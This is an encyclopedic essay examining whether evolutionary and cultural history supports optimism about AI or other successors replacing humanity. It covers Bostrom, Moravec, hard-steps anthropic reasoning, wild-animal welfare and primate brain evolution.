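# Evolutionary and cultural arguments about the value of humanity's intelligent successors

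## The argument from evolution and culture, step by step

Human beings shape most of what happens on Earth, but they may not always do so. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems could take over this role, as could "uploads" (human minds copied into computers), a species that evolves from ours, or a civilisation from another star. A *successor* is any intelligent being or civilisation that takes over from present humanity as the main shaper of the future. If minds unlike ours take over, does the history of life give reason to expect the future to be good?

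The case for answering yes starts from evolution's record. Life began without minds, and it now includes animals that feel and one species that has built languages, sciences, courts and moral codes. If evolution tends to work like this, then whatever comes after us will probably have a social life, a culture and a morality of its own, and a future it controls will probably be worth having. This argument rests on the general belief that evolution's past record gives good grounds to expect desirable results from it in future. Bostrom (2004), a philosopher then at Oxford, named this belief the "Panglossian view" in *The Future of Human Evolution*, where he aimed to undermine it.

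The argument relies on two processes. The first is *selection*, in which variants that persist longer or copy themselves more come to make up more of a population, whether or not anyone intends it. Genes are the textbook case, but selection also works on customs, firms and computer programs, so long as they vary and pass their features on. Bostrom's example of a custom is the opposition to all birth control among the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect. In the 1953 study he cites, Hutterite women had nine children on average, and this opposition became more common as the sect grew.

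*Cultural evolution* is change in what a population knows and does, as people learn from one another, keep some practices and drop others. It can be much faster than genetic change, because a useful skill can spread within one lifetime. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Genes take a back seat as culture drives human evolution forward* (2025), Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine argue from a review of the evidence that culture is overtaking genes as the main force in human evolution. Culture also accumulates, so people now rely on legal codes and technologies that no individual could have invented alone. None of this has to be passed on through DNA, so successors without DNA might carry it on.

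### The six steps

Set out in full, the optimistic argument makes six claims.

1. Direction: evolution tends to produce complexity and intelligence.
2. Sociality: intelligence brings social life and culture.
3. Transfer: artificial successors will have these too, by developing them or by inheriting ours.
4. Persistence: competition will not remove them.
5. Worth: such a civilisation would be good.
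6. Replacement: its worth would make up for the loss of humanity.

For Direction, the optimist needs to show that evolution, given time, commonly produces intelligence, not just that it did so once on Earth, which everyone accepts. Sociality is also a general claim. It holds only if intelligence and social life go together widely enough that we could expect an intelligent species on another planet to have a culture too. The human case isn't enough to show this, because it could be a coincidence of our ancestry that we are both intelligent and social.

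The transfer step extends the argument from animals to machines. Artificial minds that live and work among one another might develop their own customs and norms, under pressures like those that shaped our ancestors. Or they might adopt ours, since people build them and train today's systems on an enormous amount of human writing. Neither route requires the machines to be obedient. An *unaligned AI* is an AI that is not trying to do what its makers want, and its aims could be vicious, trivial or admirable. An AI built by a tyrant would be aligned if it served him faithfully and unaligned if it ignored his orders and fed his prisoners. The optimistic argument is interesting largely because, if it works, it applies to unaligned AI too, so the long-run future could still go well even if people lost control of AI.

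The persistence step claims that, once successors exist, the things worth keeping would be among those that selection favours. Selection would continue because successors would vary and some would copy themselves more than others. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected decency to survive this process. He imagined a population of "Exes", former companies and former humans who have left Earth and its laws behind and who redesign themselves at will. Each Ex keeps a constitution of basic principles that it rarely alters. Humans can keep up personal relationships with about two hundred others, but an Ex could remember the conduct of billions, so a trustworthy Ex would find partners far more easily than a cheat. Yet Moravec also wrote that Darwinian selection would remain "the final arbiter" among constitutions, and that an entity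 which failed to keep up with its neighbours would probably be eaten.

The worth of a successor civilisation depends on whether it contains anyone for whom life can go well. A *moral patient* is a being whose welfare matters for its own sake. Most people would say that a dog is one and a corporation is not, although the corporation is in many ways more complex. Bostrom observes that we value companies and states for what they do for people, and "kill" them without remorse when they benefit no sentient creature, because we assume that they have no consciousness beyond that of their members. A civilisation could likewise be clever and rich but contain no moral patients.

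The question of whether intelligent successors make up for the loss of humanity arises only if humanity disappears. A city may flourish on land whose earlier inhabitants died in a plague, but whether its flourishing makes up for their deaths is a separate question. Moravec seems to have been comfortable with machines replacing humanity. According to the Kirkus Reviews (1998) summary of his 1998 book *Robot*, humanity enjoys a long and graceful retirement before the machines replace it entirely and carry its heritage into the wider universe.

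### Good by which standard?

People who disagree about the worth step often use different standards. One is the welfare of whoever exists, by which a future is good to the extent that the lives in it go well for those who live them, whatever kind of being they are. Another is what humans value now, which includes welfare but also friendship, art, fairness and the survival of particular families and traditions. A third is what people would value after reflection, if they knew more and had time to argue the matter through. Bostrom uses both of the last two when he asks whether alien kinds of mind would be worthwhile "from our current point of view", and then whether we would favour them "upon reflection".

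A modified version of one of Bostrom's scenarios shows how much depends on the choice. In the original, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", selection has produced a world of workers who do nothing but intense, repetitive labour, "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Humour, love, games, art, parenting and sport have disappeared because selection did not favour them. Bostrom says such a world would be radically impoverished even if the workers were conscious. In the modified version, the workers are software and enjoy all of their work.

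This future is very good by the welfare standard, possibly better than the present, since there could be trillions of workers and none of them suffers. It is poor by present human values because it lacks almost everything that people think makes a life worth living, and many people would also hold it against the workers that they are machines. People might revise that judgement on reflection, though it is hard to know how far. Bostrom thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or on silicon, so anyone who reflects as he does will stop objecting that the workers are machines. The same person might still object to the lack of friendship and art, or might come to regard that objection as a local taste that the workers have no reason to share.

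An optimist and a pessimist could therefore agree on every fact about this world and still give opposite answers. The choice of standard also changes what the earlier steps require. If only welfare counts, persistence requires that selection not eliminate conscious minds that enjoy their lives, and culture matters as a means to that. If present human values count, a long list of particular things must first be transferred to the successors and then survive selection.

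### Why each step needs its own answer

Six steps can each sound plausible and still make a weak argument together. Leave replacement aside, since it matters only if humanity is lost, and suppose that someone gives each of the other five an 80% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, so that the truth of one has no bearing on the truth of another, the chance that all five hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

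or about one in three. Replacement at the same 80% would bring it down to 26%. Even at 90% a step, the first five together reach only 59%. Someone who feels fairly sure of every step may have to accept that the argument as a whole probably fails somewhere. (The future could still turn out well, for reasons that have nothing to do with the argument.) There is a practical reason for separation too. The evidence on direction comes from biology, the evidence on persistence largely from models of selection, and replacement is a question for moral philosophy. Strong evidence on one does not automatically carry over to the others.

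The 33% is a caution, not an estimate, because the steps are not independent. If intelligence reliably brings culture among animals, that is some reason to expect artificial minds to develop culture too, and if culture is useful to those who have it, it is more likely to survive competition. The joint chance of five claims at 80% each can be anywhere from zero, if exactly one of them is false in every possible case, to 80%, if they are always all true or all false together. A more careful calculation would multiply the chance of direction by the chance of sociality given direction, and so on down the list. Those conditional chances are much harder to judge than the round numbers above.

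Multiplication also treats each step as either true or false, but value comes in degrees. Successors might keep friendship and lose art, or keep both in a small part of their civilisation. Such a future could be much worse than the optimist hopes and still contain a great deal of good.

Transfer can happen by two routes, and the argument needs only one of them. If artificial minds have a 50% chance of developing social life and culture by themselves and, independently, a 60% chance of inheriting ours, the chance that at least one route works is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4), or 80%. Inheritance also helps the optimist by bypassing the first two steps, direction and sociality, because human culture already exists, whether or not evolution had any general tendency to produce it. For an AI that inherits human culture, only transfer, persistence and worth remain. If each independently has an 80% chance of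 holding, the chance that all three hold is 51%. Aliens cannot inherit anything from us, so the argument about them still depends on direction and sociality.

### From *Mind Children* to the dispute of 2026

The idea entered the debate about AI through robotics. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted a "postbiological" future in which cultural change would sweep humanity aside in favor of intelligent machines, its "artificial progeny". He reasoned that humans depend on their genes and also on a growing body of information stored outside the genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture still needs human bodies to maintain it, but machines do more of that work every year. Once machines can handle their own maintenance, reproduction and self-improvement, culture can pass directly from one generation of them to the next, and human DNA is "out of a job". Moravec called this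 a genetic takeover, a phrase that *Memetic Takeover*, a web essay, traces to a 1982 book by A. G. Cairns-Smith about earlier takeovers in the history of life. Reviewers soon raised objections that are still current. Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, wondered how human art, which draws on a shared helplessness before death, would fare among beings who do not die. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, in The New York Review of Books in 1990, warned that if computation does not by itself produce consciousness, "insentient robots" would rule Moravec's future. He also found it almost inconceivable that anyone could trust natural selection among computer programs.

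Bostrom's 2004 paper developed the worry about selection, while others took Moravec's side. The economist Robin Hanson argued in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that AI systems are literally our descendants, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton has urged people to prepare for succession. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also used the language of descent, writing in 2017 that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants". The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* contrasts that line with his statement in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools and "not entities to replace them". By late 2026 the public argument had moved to the nearer question of whether people should hand authority to AI systems while humanity is still here. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, attacked what he calls *The Silent Consensus*, a mostly unspoken assumption that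 the end of human primacy is inevitable. He grants that machines that have read nearly the whole written record are "in some sense" heirs to it, but he wants humans to keep primacy. In November, Mills (2026) reported a clash among AI leaders over the matter in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Citing unnamed sources, the report described a view said to be common inside the AI company Anthropic, that humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post that it was "absurd" to attribute such a view to him and that turning over governance to AI was "a terrible idea"; NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes the post at length. This dispute is about who governs, whereas Moravec went further and predicted a world in which the original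 human race no longer exists.

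## Whether evolution has a direction towards intelligence and better lives

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995) that the complexity of the most complex species has risen almost without a break. For example, the most complex organisms on Earth three billion years ago were blue-green bacteria, and those of 1.5 billion years ago were probably not much more complex than an amoeba. Hardly anyone disputes this rise, but biologists disagree about why it happened and whether it would happen again if life started over, here or on another planet. The direction step of the optimistic argument depends on complexity rising again, and far enough to produce intelligence.

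### The case for a trend

Robert Wright's book *Nonzero*, which Bostrom cites as an argument for a trend in both geological and human history, starts from the game-theoretic idea of a non-zero-sum game, in which both players can gain. For example, two hunters may bring down a deer together when each alone would catch only rabbits. Cells, animals or people that find ways to achieve such joint gains do better than those that don't, so their habits spread. Larger cooperating groups can then achieve further joint gains and the process repeats, which on this view is why complexity rises.

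The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris relied instead on *convergence*, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar traits. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* recounts that he compared evolution to a drop of water running downhill along a predictable path to the ocean. He argued that the Earth has a finite set of niches and that the problems they pose have a finite number of engineering solutions, so different lineages keep arriving at the same ones. For example, when stickleback fish colonise streams with few predators, they repeatedly lose their armour plates through mutations in the same genes, according to *Towards a unified framework to study causality in Earth–life systems*. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, describes a survey with a similar result across animals, plants and yeasts.

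In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight *major evolutionary transitions*, from the first molecules enclosed in compartments, through complex cells, sex and multicellular bodies, to insect colonies and human societies with language. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a book chapter by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, describes the features these events share. Units that once reproduced independently join into a larger unit that reproduces only as a whole. The joined units divide labour, and new ways of storing and transmitting information arise.

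Agüera y Arcas extends the list to farming, cities and the Industrial Revolution, in which people and heat engines came to depend on one another. He argues that AI may be next because it combines people and machines into new and more powerful predictors. He also thinks the transitions are speeding up, since each one produces better learners. To show how far people have already merged with their machines, he considers a weapon that would destroy electronics across the United States. It would cause mass death there, but it would make no difference to the Pirahã, an Amazonian people who can walk naked into the jungle and come out with food.

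Dependence of this kind does not meet the stricter definition of a major transition that many biologists now use. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, counts only events that create a new kind of individual, whose parts work towards common reproductive goals with little conflict among themselves. New Yorkers can't feed themselves without trucks and software, but they have children independently, and companies copy AI models whether or not the users have children. Even human society is a doubtful case. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), including Szathmáry, call the questions about it controversial in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*.

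The list is not a sequence of steps towards intelligence either. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) note in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that it includes the colonies of naked mole-rats and the Portuguese man o' war, which have nothing to do with human origins. Simpler forms also persist alongside the complex ones, as *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* emphasises.

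### How cells came to cooperate

Joint gains are not enough for Wright's argument, because a partner can take the gain and contribute nothing. Animal bodies are a useful case, since their cells descend from single cells that lived and reproduced alone. Now skin, muscle and nerve cells die with the body, and only the *germ line*, the cells that become eggs and sperm, passes genes on. It is not obvious why selection would favour a gene that makes a cell sterile.

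The standard answer, which Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, set out for biologists of both evolution and development, is that the gene can spread through relatives that carry it too. It spreads when

*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *c* is the number of offspring that the altruist gives up, *b* is the number that its relatives gain, and *r* is relatedness, the chance that a relative carries the same gene by descent. Suppose that a cell gives up one descendant and its neighbours gain 1.5. If the neighbours were ordinary siblings, with *r* = 0.5, the left side would be 0.75 and the gene would die out. If they are clones, *r* = 1, the left side is 1.5 and the gene spreads.

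An animal that grows from one fertilised egg is a clone, apart from new mutations, so there is almost no genetic conflict among its cells. Starting from a single cell also exposes selfish mutations to natural selection in every generation. If an egg carries a mutation for selfish growth, the whole body that grows from it consists of selfish cells and competes badly with other bodies. Many animals also set the germ line apart early in development, so a mutation in a skin cell cannot pass to the next generation. Cancer cells escape the body's controls on division, but they normally die with their host. Some cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams, however, spread from animal to animal, and natural selection has been able to refine these in ways it cannot refine an ordinary tumour.

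Cells that are almost clonal can still cheat one another. The amoebae of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* gather into a body from separate cells, and their average relatedness in the wild is 0.98. Some cheat by turning into spores and leaving others to form the sterile stalk, and the species has remained multicellular only part of the time. In insect colonies, where relatedness is much lower, workers may prevent one another from reproducing, and Bourke regards this policing as one of the main reasons such groups stay stable. Biologists haven't settled which safeguards are necessary. Howe and colleagues describe a flatworm that has reproduced in laboratories for decades by splitting in two, without a single-cell stage, and that seems as healthy as its sexual relatives.

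So cooperation spread among cells because it benefited them and because their reproductive interests already coincided. This claim is narrower than Wright's. Unrelated partners can also merge, as happened when one microbe began living inside another and produced the complex (*eukaryotic*) cells that make up all animals and plants. But that merger has left only one surviving line of descendants, whereas multicellularity has arisen at least 25 times.

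### Contingency and the lower limit

Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist at Harvard, denied that anything like us was bound to appear. In *Wonderful Life* (1989) he discussed the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed with many ancient body plans that have since vanished. *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution* explains that Gould suggested the survivors may have lasted because of accidents, such as unpredictable environmental catastrophes, and not because the others were inferior, as was traditionally thought. He asked his readers to imagine rewinding the tape of life to that time and letting it run again. Even with a million replays, he doubted that "anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again". *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* quotes this passage to argue against him.

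Convergent evolution is a partial answer to Gould's argument. But the sticklebacks that repeatedly evolved the same traits started from nearly the same fish, with the same genes, and faced the same simple problem. A replay of evolution from the Burgess Shale would run for some 500 million years and might start from different survivors. Gould doubted that a long combination of traits would recur, and evidence that single traits often do doesn't remove that doubt.

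In *Full House* (1996) Gould questioned the trend itself. Life began near the lowest complexity a living thing can have, so random change could only spread it towards greater complexity. A simple model has a thousand lineages that start at a complexity of zero. At each step a coin toss moves each lineage one unit up or down, except that a lineage at zero can only go up. After 100 steps the median complexity is about 6 and the maximum is usually above 30. After 10,000 steps the median is about 67 and the maximum is usually above 300. The maximum keeps rising although nothing pushes lineages upwards once they have left zero, and the low levels stay the most crowded, much as bacteria remain the most numerous organisms on Earth.

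We should therefore expect the rising maximum that Ng describes even without any drive towards complexity. Ng himself quotes a colleague's observation that adaptation sometimes requires greater simplicity. To find a drive, one would have to check whether increases in complexity outnumber decreases in lineages well above the minimum.

An optimist can accept much of this, because a random walk that reliably raises maximum complexity might still reach intelligence often, given time. But complexity can increase in countless ways, most of which involve no thinking. Contingency is the more serious of Gould's objections.

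### The record that every observer would see

Bostrom has two objections to the Panglossian view of evolution's record. The first is that past progress may have been luck. This objection relies on an *observation selection effect*, a bias in evidence that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. The second is that even if past progress was inevitable, it isn't guaranteed to continue, which he develops through scenarios of future competition.

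Of a million planets with life, 900,000 produce intelligent observers on an optimistic hypothesis (90%) and 1,000 on a pessimistic one (0.1%). On either hypothesis, every observer who looks back finds an unbroken run of success from the first cell to their own species, because planets where the run broke have no observers. An observer's chance of finding such a record is therefore 1 on both hypotheses, and someone who began with even odds between them should still give even odds after learning the whole history of life on Earth. An outsider who landed on one of the million planets at random and met a civilisation would have evidence for the optimistic hypothesis, because that meeting is 900 times more likely if it is true.

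Some philosophers would treat us more like the outsider. Under the *self-indication assumption*, we should weight each hypothesis by the number of observers it implies, which here turns even odds into 900 to 1 in the optimist's favour. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, concede that this rule, if correct, would greatly undermine their case. They leave it aside because it has strange consequences. It makes an enormous or infinite universe almost certain before any astronomical observation, and it favours any theory, however bizarre, that implies enough observers.

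### Hard steps

When intelligence appeared on Earth may still be informative, even if the fact that it appeared is not. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that it had taken roughly half of the Sun's ten-billion-year life. He saw no reason for the time intelligence usually takes to evolve to be close to the Sun's lifespan, since the two depend on different processes. If it were usually much shorter, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. Carter concluded that it is usually much longer, so most planets run out of time before intelligence evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it tends to appear late.

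Carter explained this with *hard steps*, essential stages of evolution that are each unlikely to happen in the time available. Suppose that *n* such steps must occur in order while a planet stays habitable for a time *T*. Among the planets that complete all the steps in time, the share that have finished by an earlier time *t* is (*t*/*T*)ⁿ. On average, these planets finish at *nT*/(*n* + 1), which leaves *T*/(*n* + 1) of habitable time. If *T* is ten billion years and about five billion remain, *n* is 1, and Carter at first proposed one or two hard steps. Later climate models indicated that the brightening Sun will end complex life in only about a billion years. If *T* is 5.2 billion years, four steps would leave an average of 1.04 billion. Carter's update, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), raised the number of steps further.

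We can't infer how hard the steps were from their dates. On planets where a step happened, it was about equally likely to happen at any point in the short time available, whether its average wait was 100 billion years or a billion times longer.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated the chance of intelligence arising within Earth's lifetime. They considered four steps: the origin of life, eukaryotic cells, sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language. To represent ignorance about the average wait for each step, they gave equal weight to every power of ten from a bacterium's doubling time up to 10¹⁰ billion years. They then updated on the fossil dates and corrected for the selection effect, which lowered the probability that the chance was better than 1% from 18% to 0.03%. After the update, they put 89% probability on the chance being less than one in 10²⁴, which is about one over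 the number of stars in the observable universe.

Those figures depend heavily on the assumed range of average waits. The dates rule out waits much shorter than the ones observed but not long ones, and the range extends more than nine powers of ten beyond Earth's habitable life, so nearly all the waits that remain after the update are long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot distinguish long waits from extremely long ones. In a version with three steps, they would have to cap each average wait at 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that the chance of intelligence exceeds one in ten. They consider that cap unreasonably strict, given how little anyone knows about the origin of life, and that seems fair. But it means that the dates only fail to rule out that we are extremely rare, which is a weaker result than showing that we are. *On the foundations of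 anthropic reasoning* (2026) makes a more modest claim, that our late arrival is only "weak evidence" that life seldom develops into intelligence.

Mills and colleagues (2025) dispute Carter's starting point, which was that it is hard to think of a reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. There are several possible geological reasons, and the most obvious is a lack of oxygen. People need at least 53 to 59% of the present oxygen level to live in a place for long, and the air has reliably held that much for only about the last 9% of Earth's history. Open fires need about 88% of the present level. If intelligence could not have evolved much earlier, it may have evolved fairly quickly once it could.

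They also doubt that the steps were unique. Later species may have wiped out the traces of other origins, or the first arrivals may have taken the niche and kept latecomers out. Photosynthesis could have destroyed the conditions for a second origin of life by filling the air with oxygen. Their example of how traces could be lost is *Paulinella*, an amoeba that took in a photosynthetic bacterium some 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the ancestor of plants. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know that this had happened twice.

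Mills and colleagues claim to offer a testable alternative rather than a refutation. Their alternative requires that the rise of oxygen was likely. If most planets with photosynthesis never get an oxygen-rich atmosphere, the outcome still depends on luck, but in geology instead of biology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had also tried a model in which two of the transitions had to wait for oxygen. It gave faster rates but still put over 60% of the probability on a chance below one in 10¹². This result assumed the same generous range of waiting times.

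### What could escape the selection effect

Better evidence would come from events that our own existence did not require. Intelligent observers could have evolved on Earth even if every octopus were stupid, so the octopus's use of tools is some evidence of how readily evolution produces intelligence. Its last common ancestor with mammals was presumably a tiny marine worm. Crows use tools too. The biologist Ernst Mayr applied this kind of reasoning to both eyes and intelligence. Eyes that form images have evolved perhaps 40 times, so he called their evolution "not at all improbable", but he noted that only one of some 50 billion species had evolved our kind of intelligence. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that many unlikely paths can together make a result likely. Mills and colleagues add that humans may have closed the niche for our kind of intelligence by driving out rivals such as the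 Neanderthals, although Neanderthals were too closely related to us to count as much of an independent case.

Ratcliff, Fankhauser and colleagues (2015), in *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, found that disabling a single gene turns yeast into multicellular clusters, because daughter cells no longer separate from their mothers. These clusters are far simpler than animals, but they show that a first step towards multicellularity can be easy.

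The earliest steps are much harder to test, because we share them with octopuses, crows and yeast. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that finding a second, unrelated form of life would practically rule out extremely long waits for the first step, as would evidence that life appeared within five million years of the Earth becoming habitable. Telescopes may help test later steps. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis is hard, astronomers should find many planets with life whose air is like the early Earth's, and few or none whose air contains oxygen.

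Current evidence gives some support to the claim that clever species tend to evolve once animals exist, but little to the claim that animals tend to evolve once a planet has life. Only one species is known to have developed science. This weakens the case for expecting intelligent aliens, but it has no bearing on how good their civilisation would be if they existed.

### Whether lives have got better

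A trend towards intelligence would not by itself be a trend towards better lives. Ng defined an animal's welfare as its enjoyment minus its suffering over time, and argued that in nature this is probably negative. A dog has about seven pups in a litter, an American lobster lays 8,500 eggs at a spawning and a common scallop lays two million. If a population is stable, each mother leaves on average only one daughter that survives to breed. The other offspring starve or get eaten, mostly when young, and Ng found it hard to imagine that such lives are good on balance.

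Selection does not correct this. In one of his examples, each adult has ten offspring. Three survive to breed and have a lifetime welfare of +2 each, while the other seven have −1 each. Their total welfare is −1, and the population triples every generation. With five offspring and two survivors, the total would be +1, but the population would only double. Selection favours having ten offspring because the population grows faster.

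Ng supported the argument about numbers with a model, but made a mistake in analysing it. In the model, pleasure and pain are incentives, and the body uses resources to produce both. When *n* animals fail for each one that succeeds, pain is produced *n* times as often as pleasure, so selection favours milder pain, and each failure hurts less than each success pleases. Ng thought he had proved that there would still be more suffering than enjoyment in total, because failures are more numerous, and called this result the "Buddhist Premise". Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, showed that either total can be larger.

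Suppose that the intensity of a feeling equals its cost raised to a power *a* between 0 and 1, and that eight animals fail for each that succeeds. If *a* is ¾, the enjoyment from one success is 512 times as intense as the suffering from one failure, so total enjoyment is 64 times total suffering. If *a* is ¼, the enjoyment from a success is only twice as intense as the suffering from a failure, and total suffering is four times total enjoyment. If *a* is ½, the totals are equal. Nobody has measured *a* or knows whether feelings follow such a curve. In a blog post, *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?* (2019), Groff warned that both the old and the corrected model are probably deeply flawed.

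The argument from numbers still holds after the correction, but it depends on which animals can suffer. The largest broods are produced by animals such as scallops and oysters, whose capacity to feel is most in doubt, and Ng agreed that an animal without feelings has no welfare. If newly hatched larvae feel nothing, most of the supposed victims do not suffer. In Groff and Ng's illustration, however, the balance may lean further towards suffering in species with more intense conscious experience. This result is tentative, but it gives no reason to assume that animals with richer minds have happier lives.

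Human history looks better, but the improvement is very recent. Life expectancy at birth was around 30 years worldwide in 1800 and is now above 70. Bostrom, who doesn't assume that things turn out for the best, lists longer lives, higher productivity and better social organisation among the enormous improvements of the past few hundred years. In England before the eighteenth century, according to data Agüera y Arcas discusses, wages rose when plague cut the population and fell when it recovered. Industrial machinery eventually allowed both to grow together. The gains also went only to humans. Ng thought that factory farming would need some legal minimum standards to bring the animals' welfare up to zero, and people now raise and kill tens of billions of land animals a year.

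Violence is the most disputed part of the record. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over millennia and over decades. He cited high rates of violent death in many societies without states, a fall in European homicide by a factor of ten or more since the Middle Ages, and the absence of war between the great powers since the early 1950s. The fall in homicide is fairly well established. The main dispute is about war, because a few enormous wars account for most war deaths and long periods of peace can occur by chance. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2018) analysed wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that the peace since 1945 would have to last another century or more before it stood out statistically from the earlier pattern.

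The selection effect also applies here in a small way, because nobody could have survived to record a nuclear war that killed everyone. The lack of one in our past is therefore no evidence that such wars are unlikely. The lack of smaller wars between great powers does provide some evidence, since people would have survived to record them.

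## How intelligence, social life and culture are connected in animals

The intelligent animals that people know best, such as apes, dolphins and crows, mostly live in groups and learn from one another. The sociality step generalises from such cases to the claim that intelligence brings social life and culture. If intelligence tends to make animals social, we should expect intelligent successors to be social too. But group living may instead have made our ancestors intelligent, in which case a mind that became intelligent in another way need not be social.

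### The social brain hypothesis

According to the *social brain hypothesis*, which the anthropologist Robin Dunbar developed, primates evolved large brains to cope with life in groups. In the strict version, as *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* sets it out, primates live together to solve an ecological problem, such as predators. But group members compete for food and disagree about where to go and when to rest, so the group falls apart unless they can manage their relationships, which takes a large brain.

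In 1992 Dunbar compared 38 genera of primates. Those that lived in larger groups had a larger neocortex, a region involved in memory and learning, relative to the rest of the brain. He extended the trend to humans and predicted groups of about 150, now known as "Dunbar's number". Several later studies found the same correlation, but according to *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed* most of them used the same brain data, so they support it less strongly than studies with separate data would.

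Brain size is also only a rough guide to intelligence. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) tested cognition directly in 96 lemurs from six species. Species with larger groups did better on a test of social cognition but no better on a nonsocial one. Group living may therefore improve social skills without making an animal more intelligent in general.

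The main challenge came from Alex DeCasien and colleagues at New York University, who studied 144 primate species, more than three times as many as earlier work. They sorted the species by diet and by several social measures, including group size and mating system, and controlled for body size and shared ancestry. According to *Why are primates big-brained?* (2017), the university's press release, diet predicted brain size but the social measures did not. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters. Fruit grows in scattered places at different times and often has a tough skin, so finding and opening it may take more thought. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien adds that fruit is also more nutritious, which helps to fuel a large brain.

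Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses and argued that the social and ecological camps had measured different things. Social measures were associated with relative brain size (brain size given body size) in only 7 of 15 studies, whereas a leafy diet was associated with small relative brains in 6 of 7. When researchers used the relative size of the neocortex instead, social measures were associated with it in 6 of 6 studies and ecological measures in 1 of 5. Shultz and Dunbar think relative brain size reflects how large a brain an animal's resources can support, while the neocortex and absolute brain size reflect how well it can think. They acknowledge that many of the studies share data, which makes these counts weaker evidence than they seem.

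Diet and social life probably both affect the evolution of primate brain size. In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) analysed 128 species with a method that allows for brains still adapting to a recent change in diet or social life. Diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not. Brains became larger relative to body size in lineages that moved to more complex social systems, and smaller in those that switched to eating leaves. But group size, Dunbar's original measure, had a slight effect in the opposite direction to the one he predicted. Doubling it would shrink the brain by 2.7% over the 73 million years of the primate family tree. The relative importance of diet and social life may also differ between parts of the brain. *Linking the evolution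 of two prefrontal brain regions* found that population density, a stand-in for social demands, mattered about as much as daily travel distance for one frontal region and had no clear effect on another.

These correlations don't show which came first. Shultz and Dunbar argue from timing that brains grew to handle social life and that primates later used them to find food. Stable groups appeared when primates switched from being active at night to being active during the day, whereas tool use and the extraction of hidden food appeared in only a few lineages, mostly recently. If Shultz and Dunbar are right, this is a problem for the optimist, because social life would have produced intelligence and not the reverse. However, the early groups may not have needed large brains. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) point out in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* that brains which had grown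 for other reasons might also have let animals live in larger groups.

### A model of human brain growth

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, used a mathematical model to try to identify causes. In the model, a female divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body as she grows. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, but it gives her skills that help her obtain more. She uses these skills on four kinds of challenge: alone against the environment, with a partner against the environment, alone against another individual, and with a partner against another pair. The model calculates the brain and body sizes that evolve under a given mix of challenges.

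The mix that best reproduced modern human sizes was 60% solitary challenges from the environment, 30% cooperative ones and 10% competition between groups, with no competition between individuals. These percentages describe the challenges people faced, not how much each type contributed to brain growth. Cooperation made brains smaller in the model, because people who can rely on a partner's skills need fewer of their own. "Social demands fail to lead to human sized brains," González-Forero told reporters in *How human brains became so big* (2018). Difficult environments were not enough either, because human-sized brains evolved only if learning remained useful at high levels of skill. He thought culture was the likely reason it did, since people with skilled teachers always have more to learn.

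This result calls for caution because the model does not include culture explicitly, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles know of no data against which to check the 60:30:10 mix. Some of the model's evolutionary paths are also unrealistic. For example, the brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 grams and almost a kilogram before it settles. In a later version of the model, selection acts only on fertility, and the large brain is a by-product of development. By contrast, *Collective action and the collaborative brain* called the evidence for ecological causes in the human record relatively weak and reported that climate and parasites mattered much less than population density. Still, the model shows that ecological challenges and culture could have produced human brains without escalating competition to outwit others.

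### Cumulative culture

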